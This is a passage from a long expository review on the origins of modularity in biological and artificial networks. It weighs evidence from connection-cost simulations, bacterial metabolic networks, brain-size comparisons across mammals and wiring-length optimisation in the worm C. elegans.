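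Selection for low connection cost also improved performance. The median network evolved with this selection made no mistakes, whereas the median network evolved for performance alone was right 98 percent of the time, with about five errors in 256 pictures. Clune and colleagues suggest that the networks with lower connection costs were easier to improve because they had fewer connections to tune and because a mutation in one module did not disturb the other.

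They also searched for the best network at every combination of cost and Q. They found perfect networks throughout this range, so selection for performance alone gave modular ones no advantage. Among the lower-cost perfect networks, however, Q rose as cost fell, and the lowest-cost networks were highly modular. Many runs with a connection cost ended in this low-cost, high-Q region, but none of the runs without one did.

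Clune and colleagues took 50 perfect networks evolved with a connection cost and 50 evolved without one, then changed the goal from "left and right" to "left or right". The networks evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the others. When the goal changed from "or" to "and" instead, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. Modules that arose as a byproduct of saving wire might therefore have spread further because they made populations more evolvable. This would support theories that modules are selected because they speed up adaptation, since that selection cannot begin until some networks are modular enough to adapt fast. But the connection cost still applied after the goal changed, and the networks evolved with it also had fewer connections to adjust, so the experiment does not show that modules alone made them adapt faster.

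### Counting connections, shuffling inputs and changing the task

Pixels on the left of the retina lie next to one another, so a preference for short connections might separate left from right whatever the task. Clune and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a cost that depended only on the number of connections. The median Q was 0.36, and the left and right inputs were in separate modules in 52 percent of runs, almost as often as before. The networks divided the task less cleanly, with only 10 percent of runs producing a separate unit with the right answer for each half.

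In another version, the cost again depended on connection length, but the program shuffled the positions of the inputs at the start of each run. Q was 0.35, and many networks still processed the left and right pixels separately, even though their positions were now mixed together. In these simulations, therefore, having few connections is enough to produce modules, even if the connections are not short.

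Further checks ruled out some other causes. Using a random number instead of the connection cost as the second objective did not have the same effect, and neither did making mutations delete connections more often, as the previous section described. Networks with a connection cost also developed a module for each subtask in nearly every run when the task was to compute five separate XORs, or XORs of other XORs.

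With a constant goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as modularly varying goals did at their most effective speed, and combining the two produced more than either alone. Networks with the cost still became modular when the goals changed too slowly to have much effect by themselves. This matters for brains because their environments may change slowly or in ways that do not recombine the same subtasks.

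Researchers have since used connection costs as an engineering tool. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) reviews simulations in which a connection cost helped evolving networks learn new skills while retaining old ones, and solve problems made of several subproblems.

### Modules within modules

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, asked whether a connection cost also produces hierarchy, in which modules consist of smaller modules. In their main task, a network could compute the AND of each neighbouring pair among its eight inputs, then the XOR of each pair of results, and then the AND of the last two values. Networks were scored only on their final answer, so they could also reach it in other ways.

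In 30 runs with a cost on connections, the networks became more hierarchical and more modular than in 30 runs without one, and more of their units computed one of the intermediate steps. Networks without a cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer and took longer to reach similar performance.

Hierarchy and modularity rose together, with a correlation of 0.92, so Mengistu and colleagues added a condition that favoured good performance, low connection cost and *low* modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a new task. A connection cost can thus lead a network to break a problem into parts without raising its modularity score. Mengistu and colleagues conclude that hierarchy speeds up adaptation independently of modularity, but these networks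 also had fewer connections to adjust, which could account for some of the speed.

### How much of the higher score comes from sparsity?

To see why a connection cost had these effects, Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, requiring only that every input had a path to the output. Even without selection, networks with fewer connections were more modular and more hierarchical. Losing connections for any reason may therefore raise a population's Q.

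Guimerà and colleagues and Reichardt and Bornholdt found this same effect in larger random networks. Clune and colleagues reported Q, not Qm, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 may combine the direct effect of fewer connections with a real concentration of connections inside modules. For the same reason, 0.42 is not comparable with the Qm of 0.35 that Kashtan and Alon obtained on this task with changing goals.

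In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) measured how sparsity affects modularity in random networks of ten genes. The best division into modules had an average Q of 0.278 in networks with 20 links and 0.135 in those with 50. This difference of about 0.14 is more than half the rise that Clune and colleagues reported. The difference disappeared when Espinosa-Soto compared each network with shuffled copies of itself. Gene networks have no layers, so these figures are only a rough guide to the retina networks.

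A simple example shows that sparsity could in principle account for the whole rise. Suppose the eight pixels feed four units in pairs, these feed two units in pairs, each of the two passes its signal to one unit in the third layer, and both of those feed the output. This tree has 17 nodes and 16 connections. Cutting one of the two connections to the output leaves eight connections in one module and seven in the other, so that

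$$Q = \frac{15}{16} - \left(\frac{17}{32}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{15}{32}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

This Q is slightly higher than the median that Clune and colleagues found with a connection cost. It does not depend on which pixels feed which units, so a tree that mixed left and right pixels throughout would have the same Q.

But such a tree would fail the other test, because its modules would not match the two halves of the retina. There are 35 ways to divide eight inputs into two groups of four, and only one separates left from right. If evolution had distributed the inputs at random, the modules would have matched the task in at most 3 percent of runs. They matched in 52 percent when the cost depended only on the number of connections, so neither sparsity nor the position of the pixels explains the match. The match is therefore better evidence than the modularity score that selection for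 low cost produced networks that reflect the structure of the task.

Espinosa-Soto also tested whether sparsity raises modularity beyond the level of shuffled networks. The mutation rule in these simulations determined how many links the gene networks tended to have. With selection for a single activity pattern, modularity did not rise when the typical number of links fell from 40 to 20. With selection for two patterns that required separate groups of genes, it rose in both sparse and dense networks, but more in sparse ones. Modularity was 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the shuffled copies in networks with about 30 of the 100 possible links, compared with 1.3 in those with about 70. Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity, but amplifies the effect of selection that favours modules.

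These simulations tested sparsity rather than connection cost. Mutation that keeps a network sparse removes links whether or not they are useful, whereas selection under a connection cost favours networks that have lost the links they can best do without. On a divisible task, these include many of the links between the parts. Sparsity may still be an important step in the process. Livingston (2017) reports that when Bernatskiy and Bongard selected for both performance and low connection cost, populations that started with sparse networks became modular faster than those that started with dense ones.

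Connection costs can fall without networks becoming modular. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) selected reservoirs for how well they predicted chaotic patterns in space and time generated by an equation. A reservoir is a network with random connections, including loops, in which training changes only the final step that turns its activity into an output. Over the generations, the average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29, although selection did not act on it directly. The average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero.

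Dehghani interprets this as selection holding modularity at an intermediate level, around 0.44 on a scale from the lowest to the highest value observed. But those values ran only from −0.028 to 0.036, so 0.44 corresponds to a Q of about zero, meaning the networks were no more modular than expected by chance. They had little opportunity to evolve modules, because selection acted on just five settings, such as network size and the average number of links. The program drew the individual connections at random, so a modular wiring pattern could not pass from parent to offspring. It also identified modules with a method that does not search for the highest Q, which may be why even sparse networks scored near zero. The study is therefore weak evidence against the cost explanation, though it shows that a network's costs can fall without a rise in measured modularity.

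### Modules on a task with no parts

Clune and colleagues also tried a task that does not divide into a left and a right half. The networks had to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. Q was again higher with a connection cost than without one, though lower than on the ordinary retina task.

A high score need not reflect a division of labour here. For example, a network could feed all eight pixels into a single unit that counts them and sends the answer to the output through one unit in each remaining layer. This network has 12 nodes and 11 connections. Its best division puts the pixels and the counting unit in one module and the last three nodes in another, which gives a Q of 0.26. The first module does all the computation, and the second only passes on the answer. The evolved networks may have looked different, but this one shows that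 a network with few connections can have a fairly high Q on a task that has no separate parts.

This result helps the cost explanation because it means brains could have become structurally modular even if natural tasks were hard to separate. The drawback is that such modules would not have to be functionally specialised. If a brain area belongs to a module only because that arrangement reduces wiring, the module's borders need not correspond to any particular ability.

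Dividing a network into modules can also help evolution when the modules don't match parts of the task. Ellefsen and colleagues made a version of the retina task with no separable halves by randomly choosing 64 of the 256 pictures as targets. They rewarded networks for dividing into modules differently from the rest of the population, and this could improve performance even on tasks with no separable parts. The reward probably helped because it kept the population trying different structures instead of settling on one.

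### Why saving gates destroyed modules

Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost their modules when the goal stopped changing and selection favoured fewer gates, whereas selection for fewer connections created modules in the retina networks. This contrast does not show that saving units and saving connections have opposite effects, because every NAND gate has two inputs, so removing a gate also removes two connections. A non-modular circuit of ten gates has 20 connections and a modular one of eleven gates has 22, so pressure for fewer connections would also have destroyed the modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. The retina networks that evolved with a cost on connections had fewer units as well as fewer connections.

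The subtasks do not explain the difference either. Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to compute XORs, and so did some of the networks in which Clune and colleagues obtained separate modules with a connection cost.

The structure of the lowest-cost solution depends on the components. A NAND gate does very little, so a circuit needs several for each XOR and can save some by using the same gate in both comparisons. A unit in the retina networks can combine many inputs. If it works for both halves of the retina, it needs connections from both, so sharing it may save a unit without saving any connections. In the search across costs and Q values, the lowest-cost perfect retina networks were modular. Nobody can carry out such a search for a brain. Even for the retina task, checking every possible network would take about $10^{79}$ years.

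Whether a connection cost favours modules also depends on how the cost rises with connection strength. In the matrix model of Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, the penalty on squared strengths favoured many weak links over a few strong ones and so worked against modules. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) found a similar contrast in trained networks. The networks learned five arithmetic rules, and the researchers measured specialisation as how far each connection affected only one rule. In the last hidden layer, specialisation averaged 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a penalty proportional to connection strength, which pushes weak connections to zero. A penalty on squared strengths, which mostly shrinks connections without removing them, produced less specialisation than the proportional penalty.

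This measure concerns functional specialisation, so it does not show that the networks formed densely connected groups. But it supports the view that a connection cost separates functions when it removes connections altogether. In a biological brain, this effect would depend on whether a weak connection costs almost as much as a strong one. A thin axon still has to cross the whole distance to its target, so halving the effect of its signals need not halve its cost.

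Network size may also matter. According to *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, small modular networks are relatively inefficient, while large modular networks are slightly more efficient than non-modular ones. This advantage did not drive the evolution of modularity in the paper's simulations. Still, the difference suggests that sharing parts could save resources effectively in a circuit of ten gates but poorly in a large brain.

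### Does the cost have to be finely balanced?

John Wentworth, who discusses the theory of changing goals in the online essay *Evolution of Modularity*, has given two reasons to doubt that connection costs are the main cause of modularity in biology. First, if these costs were a binding constraint, connections should use up a large share of an organism's resources, but Wentworth thinks they rarely do. A bacterium, for example, needs few copies of its signalling molecules, so making them takes few resources. Second, Wentworth argues that the mechanism is fragile, because a cost that is too low has no effect and one that is too high outweighs the benefit of having connections at all. Modularity occurs in nearly every organism and at many levels of organisation, so Wentworth expects its cause to work without such a delicate balance.

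The simulations address part of the second objection. Clune and colleagues varied the share of selection comparisons that took cost into account from 10 to 100 percent. With a constant goal, networks with a cost were more modular and performed better than networks without one at every setting. Most networks had strange structures and performed poorly only when the goal kept changing and cost counted as much as performance.

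However, this test varied how often connection cost counted, not how much performance a network should give up to save a connection. The algorithm never sets that tradeoff. It keeps some networks with low connection costs and some that perform well, and Clune and colleagues reported the best performer from each run. An animal has only one overall fitness, in which wiring and performance trade off at a particular rate. The robustness of the simulations does not show that modules would evolve over a wide range of these rates.

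The rate hardly matters once several networks solve the retina task perfectly, because none can perform better and selection between them depends only on cost. Even a tiny cost can then favour modules in the simulation, which calculates performance and wiring exactly, so any difference can affect selection. In nature, luck also affects which animals survive, and in a population of 10,000 it would usually outweigh an advantage much smaller than one in 10,000. Animals also rarely reach a ceiling like a perfect score, since seeing a little better or reacting a little sooner may always help. Natural selection would therefore often involve a trade-off between wiring and performance, so Wentworth's concern about balance still applies.

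The same reasoning weakens the objection about resources without removing it. Selection acts on the difference that one more connection makes, so wiring can influence an animal's evolution without using most of its resources. But if all of an animal's wiring together uses few resources, removing one connection saves even less. Wentworth accepts that the human brain may be an exception, because it uses enough resources for connection costs to be a major cause of its modularity. But worms and flies also have modular connectomes, and explaining their modules in the same way would require evidence that wiring uses significant resources in small nervous systems too.

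## Comparisons across species: variable habitats and larger brains

Researchers can look for the effects of these pressures outside simulations by comparing living species. If changing goals produce modules, species from changeable habitats should have more modular networks than species from stable ones. If pressure to limit wiring produces modules, larger brains should be more modular, because their long connections span greater distances.

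### Bacteria in changeable habitats

The best-known test of the theory of modularly varying goals is *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007), which compared the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species. In these networks, each node is a chemical compound, and a link joins two compounds if a reaction converts one into the other. The paper left out compounds such as water, which take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything.

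The theory could apply to metabolism because a bacterium's surroundings determine which compounds it has to make. If the amino acid histidine is available, the cell can import it and make less itself. Otherwise, it must make its own. A changing habitat can therefore require different combinations of the same subtasks.

Parter and colleagues sorted the species into six classes, ranked by how much their habitats vary. From least to most variable, the classes were bacteria that depend on a host (such as *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids), specialists of places such as hot vents in the sea floor, bacteria of open water, free-living bacteria that often associate with a host (such as *E. coli*), species found in several kinds of habitat, and soil bacteria. The ranking was a judgement, but one independent measure supported it. The share of genes that code for transcription factors, the proteins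 that switch other genes on and off, rose with the rank, as expected if changing conditions require more regulation.

Modularity, measured as Qm, also rose with habitat variability rank, with a correlation of 0.63. Bacteria from variable habitats had larger networks too, so Parter and colleagues checked whether size explained the result. When they reduced every network to 60 compounds, the correlation was still 0.59. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24, and habitat accounted for only about 6 percent of the remaining variation in modularity, compared with 40 percent before. The habitat classes were also very uneven in size. Three of them held 105 of the species, while the soil class had three species and the open-water class four, so the correlation depends largely on the contrast between host-dependent bacteria and two broad groups of more versatile ones.

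A comparison of *E. coli* with its relative *Buchnera* suggests how a stable habitat could reduce modularity. *E. coli* has two separate pathways from the compound PRPP to the compound AICAR. One makes histidine and the other makes purines, which are building blocks of DNA. *E. coli* may need either pathway without the other, depending on what its surroundings supply. *Buchnera* constantly makes histidine for its aphid host. This also yields AICAR, which its purine pathway can use, and the two pathways have partly merged. Similarly, when the goal stopped changing, Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits lost their modules by using the same gates for both subtasks.

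### The correlation disappears with better data

Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species, using the same habitat ranks. The correlation between habitat and modularity was 0.31 with an older database of metabolic reactions and −0.03 with an updated one. The method was the same both times, so the difference must come from the reactions listed in the databases. The correlation with the older database was still only half of what Parter and colleagues had reported, perhaps partly because Takemoto defined links differently, by following carbon atoms from one compound to the next.

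Missing reactions can make a network look more modular than it is. For example, two triangles joined by a single link have a modularity (Q) of 0.36, but adding two missing links between them lowers Q to 0.17. These gaps can create a false correlation between modularity and habitat only if they differ between bacteria from stable and variable habitats.

The database update enlarged the average network by 59 percent in compounds and 69 percent in links. In bacteria from variable habitats, a larger share of the new links joined compounds already in the network, and such links can connect different modules. In host-dependent bacteria, more of the new links came with new compounds, as parts of whole pathways missing from the old database. A new pathway can form its own module, so adding it need not lower the modularity score, Qm. Average Qm fell by 0.07, and it fell most in bacteria from variable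 habitats, which removed their apparent lead. Takemoto presents this explanation as speculation, but it is supported by the finding that Qm tended to fall more in species with a larger share of new links between known compounds, with a correlation of −0.56.

Takemoto then looked for other influences on modularity in 383 bacteria. Networks were slightly less modular in species that need oxygen and in species that live at very high temperatures. Oxygen may add reactions at the edges of the network, while heat may disable enzymes and remove links. These differences were small, and Takemoto did not rule out an effect of habitat, since the six habitat classes may be a poor measure of how much a habitat varies. They are an even poorer measure of whether a habitat keeps recombining the same subtasks, as the theory requires.

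Even a reliable correlation would not have shown which caused the other, because bacteria that already had modular networks might have colonised new habitats more easily. Takemoto (2015), in *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity*, later found no general effect in flies and mammals either. These were also networks of metabolic reactions, not neurons.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on nervous systems, which would rank animals by the variability of their habitats and compare the modularity of their connectomes. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, found that mammals with brains of similar size differ in their wiring. They list ecological adaptation, ancestry, behaviour and the folding of the cortex as possible reasons, but did not test the role of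 ecological adaptation. The theory of changing goals therefore has strong support from simulations, little from metabolism and none yet from comparisons of brains.

### Why larger brains must be less connected

Comparative evidence on cost is much better, because brain size is easy to measure and there is a clear argument for why it should matter. Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, considered what would happen if brains grew while every neuron kept direct links to the same share of the others. With $N$ neurons, each linked to a share $f$ of the rest, the number of connections is

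$$C = fN(N-1) \approx fN^2$$

If each neuron connects to 10 percent of the others, a brain of 1,000 neurons has about 100 connections per neuron and about 100,000 in total. A brain of 10,000 neurons has about 1,000 per neuron and about 10 million in total, so ten times as many neurons require a hundred times as many connections.

The connections also become longer. If the neurons stay as tightly packed, a brain with ten times the volume is about 2.15 times as wide, so the total length of fibre grows about 215-fold. The extra fibre takes up space and pushes the neurons further apart, which lengthens the connections again. Ringo concluded that a large part of any increase in brain size would go into maintaining the connections, and that the longer axons would slow the brain's computations. As brains grow, each neuron therefore has to communicate directly with a smaller share of the others.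 If the neurons in the larger brain kept 100 connections each, the number of connections would grow only tenfold, but each neuron would reach 1 percent of the others instead of 10 percent.

In real brains, the share of possible connections that exist does fall steeply with size. *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* (Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues, 2016) gives ranges for the mammalian cortex of $10^7$ to $10^{10}$ neurons and $10^{11}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the contact points between neurons. If the smallest cortex has the fewest synapses and the largest has the most, the smallest has at most one synapse for every 1,000 possible connections and the largest at most one for every 100,000. White matter grows somewhat faster than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, but far too slowly to keep the share constant. In the data of Puxeddu and colleagues, a tenfold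 increase in grey matter went with a roughly 14-fold increase in white matter.

Ringo suggested that larger brains may be more specialised because their connections are sparser. But sparsity alone does not raise Qm; larger brains must also lose more links between groups than within them. They might do so because links between distant groups take the most material and energy to maintain.

The connections between the two hemispheres are among the longest in the brain. In 1994, Ringo and colleagues predicted that large brains would have relatively strong connections within each hemisphere and relatively weak ones between them. They trained an artificial network with two halves to tell patterns apart, then removed the links between the halves. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014) explain in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* that performance fell faster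 and further in the version that represented a small brain. In the version that represented a large brain, signals took longer to cross between the halves, which had learned to work more independently.

Hänggi and colleagues found this pattern among people when they scanned 138 adults with diffusion MRI, which infers the course of nerve fibres from the movement of water in the tissue. Larger brains had stronger connectivity within the hemispheres but only marginally stronger connectivity between them. The effect held among women and men separately, so it was not simply a difference between the sexes. However, these brains all belong to one species and cover a small part of the range of brain sizes over which the argument should apply.

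### Which connections larger brains lack

Horvát and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two species, mice and macaques, using tracers, which are dyes that travel back along axons from the injection site and mark the cell bodies. In both animals, the number of connections fell exponentially with length. The average connection was about 1.3 millimetres long in the mouse and 5.3 in the macaque, but the macaque's cortex is also much larger. As a share of the average distance between two areas, the macaque's connections were shorter, at about 20 percent compared with 28 percent in the mouse.

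This difference hardly shows in the share of possible links between areas that exist, which was 68 percent in the mouse and 66 percent in the macaque. Two areas count as linked even if only a few neurons connect them, so this share can stay almost the same while neurons become far less connected. The species differ more in their long links. Only about 10 percent of the possible links between the most distant areas existed in the macaque, compared with 50 to 80 percent between widely separated areas in the mouse. The macaque's long links were also much weaker. Horvát and colleagues found that the densely connected core of the mouse's network included the areas that first receive touch signals or send commands to the muscles, whereas links between such primary areas are rare in the macaque.

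With only two species, nobody can tell whether brain size or some other difference between rodents and primates caused these results. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) examined 14 primate species, from the Senegal galago, with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, to humans, with an average of 905. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and used diffusion MRI to find the links between them. In the galago, 52 percent of the possible links within a hemisphere existed, compared with 31 to 37 percent in the great apes, including humans.

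Larger brains also had a smaller share of long connections. Ardesch and colleagues classed a connection as short if it spanned less than a fifth of the brain's front-to-back length. Short connections made up 36 percent of the total in the galago, 41 percent in chimpanzees and 60 percent in humans. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, was also smaller relative to the cortex in larger brains. There was one square centimetre of callosal cross-section for every 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, and for every 211 in humans.

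Larger primate brains also had more clustering, meaning that two regions linked to the same third region were more often linked to each other. This held after Ardesch and colleagues gave all the networks the same number of links and compared each with randomly rewired copies, so sparser wiring alone does not explain the difference. Clustering is not the same as modularity, though, since a ring of regions linked only to their near neighbors is highly clustered but has no natural borders between modules.

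In *Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class*, Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues (2020) used diffusion MRI to survey 123 mammal species and reported that connectivity and wiring cost are the same across mammals. This need not contradict the primate results, because Ringo's "connectedness" is the share of neurons with a direct link, while Yaniv Assaf, in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2020), used "connectivity" for how efficiently information crosses the network. A network can lose many direct links and stay efficient if a few well-placed ones keep the routes short. "Wiring cost" must also be a relative measure here, since a cow's brain contains more fibre than a bat's.

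Assaf and colleagues also found a trade-off, in which species with fewer connections between the hemispheres had better connectivity within them. This partly agrees with Ringo but is harder to reconcile with Ardesch and colleagues' finding that routes within a hemisphere took more steps in larger primates. Ardesch and colleagues regard the two sets of results as complementary. The disagreement may come from their methods, because they compared networks with equal numbers of links and looked at each hemisphere separately, or primates may differ from other mammals.

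Puxeddu and colleagues studied modules directly in 201 animals of 103 species from the same collection of scans. The brains ranged from less than 0.1 to almost 1,600 cubic centimetres, and each was divided into 200 regions. Links within modules were denser in larger brains, with a correlation of 0.47 between density and brain volume. Regions in the same module also tended to be close together, and this tendency was stronger in larger brains. The longest links were more likely to run between modules. These trends remained when the researchers gave all the networks the same number of links.

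These trends fit the cost explanation well, although one seems to contradict it. In larger brains, pairs of regions with a costly connection were *more* likely to share a module. Puxeddu and colleagues calculated the cost of a connection by multiplying its length by the number of reconstructed fibres in it, so a short, thick bundle can cost more than a long, thin one. Modules contain many thick bundles, so the costly connections inside them need not be long.

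The study is weaker evidence about the degree of modularity. Puxeddu and colleagues conclude that larger brains are more modular, but they infer this from the density of links within modules rather than comparing Qm between species. Dense modules suggest a high Qm but do not guarantee one.

### What a correlation across species can establish

Related species are not independent cases. Suppose a survey finds that ten antelope species with large brains have more modular brains than ten bat species with small ones. Each group inherited much of its brain size and wiring from its own common ancestor, so the twenty species may amount to a single comparison between two lineages, which differ in many ways besides brain size.

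In the mammal data, a trend with brain size might only reflect ancestry, because both brain size and connectomes vary by order. *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals* found that connectomes were more similar within an order, such as the bats or the primates, than between orders. *Connectome topology of mammalian brains and its relationship to taxonomy and phylogeny* found that the difference between two species' networks grew with their evolutionary distance.

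Researchers can correct for this if they know the family tree. Ardesch and colleagues used a regression that accounts for similarity between close relatives, and still found the trends in density and clustering. When Puxeddu and colleagues took evolutionary distance into account, some of their correlations weakened but remained statistically significant. Ancestry alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the association between brain size and wiring.

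Part of this pattern could still come from how the brains were measured. The mammal survey divided every brain into 200 regions, so a region in the largest brain has about 19,000 times the volume of one in the smallest, and the analysis ignores all the wiring inside each region. The image elements were also larger in larger brains, so each one blends the signals of more fibres, which may hide thin, long tracts. The tracer experiments do not have this problem, and they also found weaker long connections in the larger of two brains. The loss of long connections is therefore more credible than the trends found only with MRI.

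If the trend is real, it supports a prediction of the explanation based on metabolic and wiring constraints, but it does not show that those constraints cause the trend. Larger brains also have more neurons and often more cortical areas, and selection for specialised areas could produce denser modules too. Puxeddu and colleagues leave open whether areas that work together moved closer to save wire, or neighbouring areas became linked first and took on similar functions later. A trend with brain size also does not explain why small brains have modules at all.

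### Losing old connections or gaining new ones

Comparing living brains does not show how their wiring came to differ. Two older hypotheses describe how this could have happened. Ebbesson (1984), in *Evolution and ontogeny of neural circuits*, proposed that brains evolve largely by parcellation, in which groups of neurons separate and each loses some of its ancestral connections. For example, an area that receives both visual and touch signals might split in two, with one part losing its touch input and the other its visual input. The brain would then have two specialised areas without having made any new type of connection. Ebbesson argued that axons in many systems follow their ancestors' paths to the same targets and do not grow into new areas. In this view, overlapping circuits are more common in generalised brains than in specialised ones.

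Parcellation can produce modules directly, because the new areas lose their connections to each other's partners. It also fits easily with the explanation based on metabolic and wiring constraints. In a modern version that Rubinov describes, pressure to save wire causes large, uniform areas to divide into smaller, more distinct ones.

Terrence Deacon's displacement hypothesis gives a larger role to new connections. Growing axons compete for space on their target cells, so an area that expands more than its neighbours has an advantage. If two areas each send 100 axons to the same target, they should get equal shares of it. If one of the areas triples in size and sends 300, it should get three quarters. It may also connect to targets that it did not reach in ancestral species.

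Displacement may or may not reduce modularity. An enlarged area that gains targets all over the brain connects modules and may become a hub. But if the invading axons replace a target's old inputs, the target may move to another module, leaving the brain as modular as before. Displacement could therefore change which areas belong to the same module without any pressure to save wire.

Parcellation would predict both the lower density of links in large primate brains and the rarity of links between primary areas in the macaque, but neither finding proves that connections were lost. The mouse's many links between primary areas may have evolved after its lineage split from the macaque's. Determining which links their common ancestor had would require data on the same connections in several other mammals. Larger brains could also have lost many old links and gained a few new ones, so a lower density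 does not rule out some invasions.

Rubinov gives more weight to displacement because realistic wiring costs did not reproduce the modules of the mouse and fly brains, but adds that more comprehensive comparisons are needed. This evidence is indirect because it weakens only the claim that saving wire drives parcellation. Areas could still divide by losing connections for another reason, such as interference between their tasks.

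The large MRI surveys cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because their regions do not correspond across species. A computer divided each brain into 200 parts according to where its fibres ended, so a given region in a bat has no counterpart in an antelope. Puxeddu and colleagues could therefore compare overall network properties but could not identify connections that a species had lost or gained. Many areas have no agreed equivalent even between the mouse and the macaque, whose brains anatomists know far better.

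## Measured wiring: how close real nervous systems come to the shortest layout

If pressure to save wire shaped nervous systems, rearranging their parts should shorten the wiring very little. To test this in a single species, such as a worm, monkey or human, researchers keep the measured connections fixed, move the neurons or brain areas to other positions on a computer, and see whether the total length of the connections falls. Engineers face the same problem when they lay out a microchip. If no rearrangement would shorten the wiring, the nervous system has optimal component placement.

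### Moving the parts and keeping the connections

In *Philosophy and Computational Neuroanatomy*, Cherniak (1994) first treated the whole brain as a single movable part and the sense organs and muscles as fixed points. Moving the brain one millimetre forward shortens each fibre leading to the front of the body by a millimetre and lengthens each fibre leading to the rear by the same amount. If more fibres lead forward, total wiring is therefore shortest when the brain is as far forward as possible. More fibres lead forward in both humans and the roundworm *C. elegans*, the only two animals for which Cherniak could find published fibre counts.

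With more parts, the number of possible layouts quickly becomes unmanageable. Three parts in three slots have 6 layouts, eleven have about 40 million, and twenty have $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. One version of the problem avoids the search by letting neurons take any position and minimising the sum of connection strength times squared distance:

$$C = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2 + \sum_{i,k} s_{ik}(x_i - f_k)^2$$

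Here $x_i$ is the position of neuron $i$ along the body, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $j$, measured, for example, by the number of synapses. The second sum covers connections of strength $s_{ik}$ to sense organs and muscles, which have fixed positions $f_k$. Without these fixed points, the best layout would put every neuron in the same spot, which would make the first sum zero.

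Suppose a worm one millimetre long has one movable neuron. It has a connection of strength 3 to a sense organ 0.1 millimetres from the front end and a connection of strength 1 to a muscle at 0.9 millimetres. The cost is $3(x-0.1)^2 + (x-0.9)^2$, which is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$6(x - 0.1) + 2(x - 0.9) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9}{3 + 1} = 0.3$$

The best position for a neuron is the average of its partners' positions, weighted by the strength of each connection. The wiring cost is 0.48 there and 0.64 halfway between the partners. When many neurons can move, the same rule applies to each, but their partners move too, so a computer has to solve all the equations together.

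If the quantity to minimize is instead plain length, $3|x-0.1| + |x-0.9|$, the best position is 0.1, right beside the sense organ. Cherniak also used plain length in his argument about the brain, which is why he placed it at the very front and not merely nearer the front than the back. A layout can be optimal by one measure and wasteful by another, and researchers have not settled how the biological burden of a fibre rises with its length.

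### The worm's ganglia and its single neurons

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and most of their cell bodies lie in clusters called ganglia. Cherniak treated eleven ganglia as movable parts and compared all 39,916,800 possible head-to-tail orders. The worm's actual order needed less fibre than any other.

An arbitrary order would be very unlikely to be the shortest of 40 million. But the result covers only the order of whole ganglia, which could be optimal even if many neurons were poorly placed within their ganglion or would fit better in another. Cherniak also found some economy within ganglia. Neurons whose outside connections all led forward tended to lie in the front half of their ganglion, and those whose outside connections all led backward in the rear half.

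Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, used an updated wiring diagram to calculate the best layout for 279 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Most of the predicted positions were close to the actual ones. According to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Chen and colleagues tried several measures of distance along the worm's body, and squared distance gave the layout closest to the real one.

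Some neurons were far from their predicted positions. Chen and colleagues suggest that axon growth and the role of command neurons, which control movement, contribute to these exceptions. A growing axon often follows an existing one, so a neuron that lays down an early path may have to start from a particular place. Command neurons in the head connect to motor neurons along much of the body, so the shortest wiring would place them farther back. Chen and colleagues then modified the cost function to allow for such factors. A cost function chosen or adjusted to fit the data will fit better, so the evidence for wire saving comes mainly from the many neurons that the simple rule already placed well.

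A second study from the same year seems to contradict this. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, found a layout of 277 worm neurons that shortened the total wiring by 48 percent. Their program repeatedly rotated three neurons among their positions and recalculated the length. Early on, it accepted some changes that lengthened the wiring, to avoid getting stuck in a layout that no small change could improve, but it increasingly favoured changes that shortened the wiring.

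Chen and colleagues measured how near each neuron was to its best position, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag measured how much total wiring length a better layout would save. Since most of the worm's connections are short, small displacements can add up to a large share of the total. Kaiser and Hilgetag also used straight-line distance in two dimensions and let any neuron take the place of any other, so a sensory neuron could move away from the tip of the nose if this brought it closer to other neurons. Some of the 48 percent saving may therefore be impossible in a living worm.

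Kaiser and Hilgetag also tried every possible swap of two neurons in the real layout, and 19 percent of the swaps shortened the wiring. No swap would do so in an optimal layout, but about half would on average in a random one, because reversing a swap that shortens the wiring lengthens it. The worm's wiring is therefore much shorter than it would be in a random layout, but not the shortest possible.

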